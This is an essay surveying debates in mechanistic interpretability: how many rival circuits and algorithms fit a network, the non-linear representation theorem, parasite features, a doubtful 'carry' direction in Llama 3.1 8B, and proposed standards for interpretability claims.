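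A perfect score on this task rules out few accounts, because there are only four combinations of inputs. An account of a language model has to fit far more cases. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results might not carry over to large models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

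These explanations may not all conflict. A network could contain one neuron that tracks "at least one input is 1" and another that tracks "only the first input is 1", and both algorithms would then describe something real. They conflict when someone claims that one of them is *the* way the network does the task. Each of the 85 circuits is enough for the task, but the network may not rely on any one of them.

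The engineers could settle their dispute about the sealed relay by intervening. In this case, many functional accounts still passed the tests even though the researchers could see and change every number in the network.

### Fitting an algorithm to a network that cannot do the task

How many accounts pass also depends on how complicated the alignment map is allowed to be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that does the task if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, and that every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output.

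These two assumptions allow the map itself to carry out the algorithm's computation, even if nothing in the network resembles the algorithm's steps. Because each input produces distinct activity in the network, a complex enough map can identify the input from that activity and look up the value that the algorithm's variable would have. Because every output is reachable, the map can then put the network into a state that produces the algorithm's answer.

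The philosopher John Searle raised a similar problem in 1992. He argued that, if running a program is defined loosely enough, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules' movement matched the program's steps. Many philosophers replied that a real match must also hold under conditions that did not occur. The 2025 theorem is more troubling because its matches do hold under interchange interventions.

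The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments also included networks that could not. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". Their algorithm records whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. They tried to match this algorithm to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters had learned the task.

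With a complicated non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, although they had random weights and couldn't complete the sentences. It also matched the small trained models that had never learned the task, though less well. The researchers had trained the map to make the swaps produce the right names, so the ability to produce them seems to have come from the map.

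The maps failed when the researchers tested them on names that were not used in training. On another task, even a non-linear map matched one algorithm only about half the time, probably because the map was still too simple. So the theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples or that a map they found would work on new ones.

### Limiting the map

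The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations and other linear maps. Many researchers already do this because they think networks store most information along straight directions, but the restriction would miss anything stored in another way. Geiger and his co-authors mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that use a direction to store which symbol occurred and the size of the activity to store its position. But they knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had turned out to be non-linear.

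A linear map can also give a false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe how this happens with the label "the part that makes verbs plural after female subjects", although English has no such rule. Suppose a layer has a gender coordinate and a number coordinate. The gender coordinate is −1 for men and +1 for women, and has no effect on verbs. The number coordinate makes the next verb plural when it is above zero, and is −0.5 in both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter".

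Someone could now choose the direction halfway between these two coordinates and copy the activity along it from the sentence about the woman into the one about the man. The sentences differ by 2 in gender and not at all in number, but the swap raises each coordinate by 1. The number coordinate goes from −0.5 to 0.5, so the model now favours "are". The model keeps gender and number separate, but the chosen direction combines them, which makes gender appear to control the verb.

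The researchers call this a *parasite feature*. They found one for the absurd label in Pythia 1B, using a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

Using a similar map, researchers found a "carry" in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy. Rotations alone had failed to find one. Swapping this "carry" changed the answers as the algorithm predicts, but the researchers had reasons to doubt the label. The direction that separated sums that need a carry from those that don't was at right angles to the direction that raised or lowered the answer by 10. In subject-verb number agreement, a genuine case, the corresponding directions were not at right angles. The researchers could also connect the carry direction to changes in the answer other than 10, which no theory of carrying would predict.

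Finally, Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions in which they had found the "carry". Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 need a carry, so a model that lost its only record of the carry might get nearly half of its sums wrong. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They acknowledge that other parts of the model might have compensated, but the result makes it unlikely that the model depends much on this "carry".

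Limiting the map excludes the most far-fetched matches but doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are genuine. Even rotations can provably produce parasite features, though under stricter conditions.

### Preferring simple accounts, or keeping several

Another reply is to prefer the simplest account that fits. Méloux and his colleagues doubt that this will help much. In their experiments, choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate, and they ask why anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

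How simple a map can be and still match a network does seem to depend partly on what the network has learned. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to complete the sentences correctly about 3,000 steps into training. The most complicated map matched it almost perfectly throughout, even before training began. Simpler non-linear maps reached a perfect match only later in training, and linear ones came close only once training had finished. A match with a simple map is therefore better evidence when the same map fails on an untrained copy of the network. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

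Geiger and colleagues suggest judging accounts by how well they extend to new cases. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that matches it, even if the mapping between the two is strange, but they deny that every such match explains much.

Their example is a task with two pairs of objects, in which the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Suppose a system has one part that checks whether the first pair matches, and another that works out the final answer directly from all four objects. No part checks the second pair. But the contents of the two parts together determine whether the second pair matches, so a suitable map can produce a variable for it, along with complicated interventions that appear to control it. The system would then implement, in their sense, an algorithm that checks each pair separately.

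The difference would matter if someone introduced new objects. A child who checks each pair separately, and who can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, should be able to do the task with arrows straight away. We have no reason to expect this of the strange system. Similarly, the maps that failed on new names probably did not describe steps that the models use.

This reply seems the most useful, because rival accounts may predict different results for new cases. But it can't decide between accounts that make the same predictions for every new case, or between the two algorithms for the staircase task, which has only four inputs and so no new cases to test.

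The remaining option is to accept that several accounts fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need to choose between accounts either. But physicists know how to translate one formulation into the other, and nobody has shown that the 45,543 labelled circuits are equivalent in this way. An engineer who wanted to repair the network would also have to know which neurons to change.

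### How much the label "carry" may claim

Several groups have proposed standards for what researchers may conclude from their evidence. The "carry" interpretation in Llama 3.1 8B is a good test of these standards because it passed a demanding experiment but is probably wrong.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, distinguish six levels of claim about a feature.

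| Level | What the claim requires | How "carry" does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activity contains some information about the feature | Passes |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder can read the feature accurately | Probably passes, since a straight line separates the two kinds of sum |
| 3. Identification | Researchers have recovered the feature's own direction | Not shown, since the map mixed two directions |
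| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the original activity | Not tested |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the route claimed | The answer changes, but probably by another route |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts results that nobody fitted it to | Fails when researchers delete the feature |

Meeting one level does not guarantee meeting those below it. A network may be able to use a feature that a linear decoder reads badly. For example, suppose one coordinate stores two rare features, with +1 for the first, −1 for the second and 0 for neither. The best linear decoder explains only half the variation in each feature, however rare they are. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second makes mistakes only when both are present and cancel out.

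The principles that Hu and colleagues propose are closer to a list of questions. One is how far a finding depends on the method of measurement. The "carry" depends on it heavily, since it appeared with one type of map and not with another. They also ask researchers to treat the choice of which part to label as a hypothesis. The carry might be spread over several layers, for instance, in which case a two-dimensional slice of one layer would be the wrong thing to label. Another question is whether the model uses the information or merely contains it, and the "carry" label does poorly on this one. If it had passed, they would want to know the carry's exact role, how it combines with the total of the tens digits, and whether other models are organised the same way.

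*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the three rungs of a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed for causal questions.

- On the first rung are associations. Researchers can tell from the model's activity whether a sum needs a carry.
- On the second are the effects of interventions. Changing this activity changes the answer by 10, on average, over the sums tested.
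- On the third are counterfactuals about a single case. If the carry had been absent when the model added 27 and 64, it would have answered 81.

Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself support a claim on a higher one. By this standard, an automatically generated label that predicts when a feature is active belongs on the first rung, even if its wording suggests a cause.

On the third rung, a researcher can rerun a neural network on exactly the same sum with one thing changed. This shows what would have happened if certain numbers in the model had been different. It is harder to know whether changing those numbers amounts to removing the carry, and the parasite feature shows how that inference can go wrong.

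In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half to say more than the evidence supported. The researchers judged each claim's strength partly by its verb, so "encodes" counted as strong even if the writer meant something weaker. They attribute the problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable. "Encodes" is also one of the filler terms that Craver warns about.

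Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, in a 2025 paper on the philosophy of interpretability, define a mechanistic explanation of a network by four conditions. It must be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a causal chain from start to finish, and be open to refutation. The "carry" explanation is about the network, and the deletion experiment shows that it is open to refutation. But the carry may not be a real thing inside the network, because the map may have created it. The explanation also doesn't trace a causal chain, since nobody has described how the ones digits set the carry or how later layers add it to the tens.

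Researchers looking for better labels are most likely to disagree about the condition on causal chains. The evidence for the Duplicate Token Heads in the indirect-object circuit would satisfy someone who asked only for interventions, but the causal chain has a gap at the step where the heads detect a repeated name. Every explanation stops somewhere, so researchers can sensibly demand a complete chain only if they first agree on what its smallest links are.

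### Whether a partial account is enough

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study of self-repair, thinks interpretability researchers should worry less about complete explanations. Joshi and colleagues report that Nanda and others argued for a pragmatic approach in 2025. Researchers would choose a measurable task that stands in for their ultimate goal and judge methods by how well they do on it. A team that hopes to catch deceptive AI systems might train a model to keep a secret and see which methods reveal it. On this view, "secret" could be a good label for a feature if the label helps people find secrets, even if nobody knows how the model uses the feature.

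Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail on the real goal. They cite decoders built on sparse-autoencoder features that failed when the data changed. Someone who knows a method's assumptions can at least check whether they still hold before relying on the method.

The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that pragmatists need a complete account. They can test a method on a wider range of tasks, and a partial account may be enough to predict where the method will fail. The reply is a bigger problem for them if the ultimate goal involves situations that nobody can test in advance.

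In late 2025, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that researchers should keep trying to understand fully how networks work. He thinks they are making progress towards circuits that are simpler and more faithful. One method is to train language models in which most connection weights are zero. Each neuron then connects to few others, so the circuits for simple tasks are much smaller and easier to follow. Designing the network to be easier to explain might reduce the number of rival accounts, but the findings may not apply to ordinary models.

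In 2024, the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued that researchers who explain an AI system piece by piece will not learn how it works as a whole, and that people need to understand the whole to judge whether it is safe. They recommended studying the system's functional organisation with the coordinated strategies that biologists use to study organisms.

The argument that naming a component's function doesn't explain the whole system is strongest for claims about what the system will *not* do. A correct label for one circuit can show how a model adds, but it can't show that no other circuit will produce a different answer. Ruling that out requires knowing about the rest of the model. The argument is weaker for everyday repairs, since a heating engineer can fix a thermostat without understanding the whole house.
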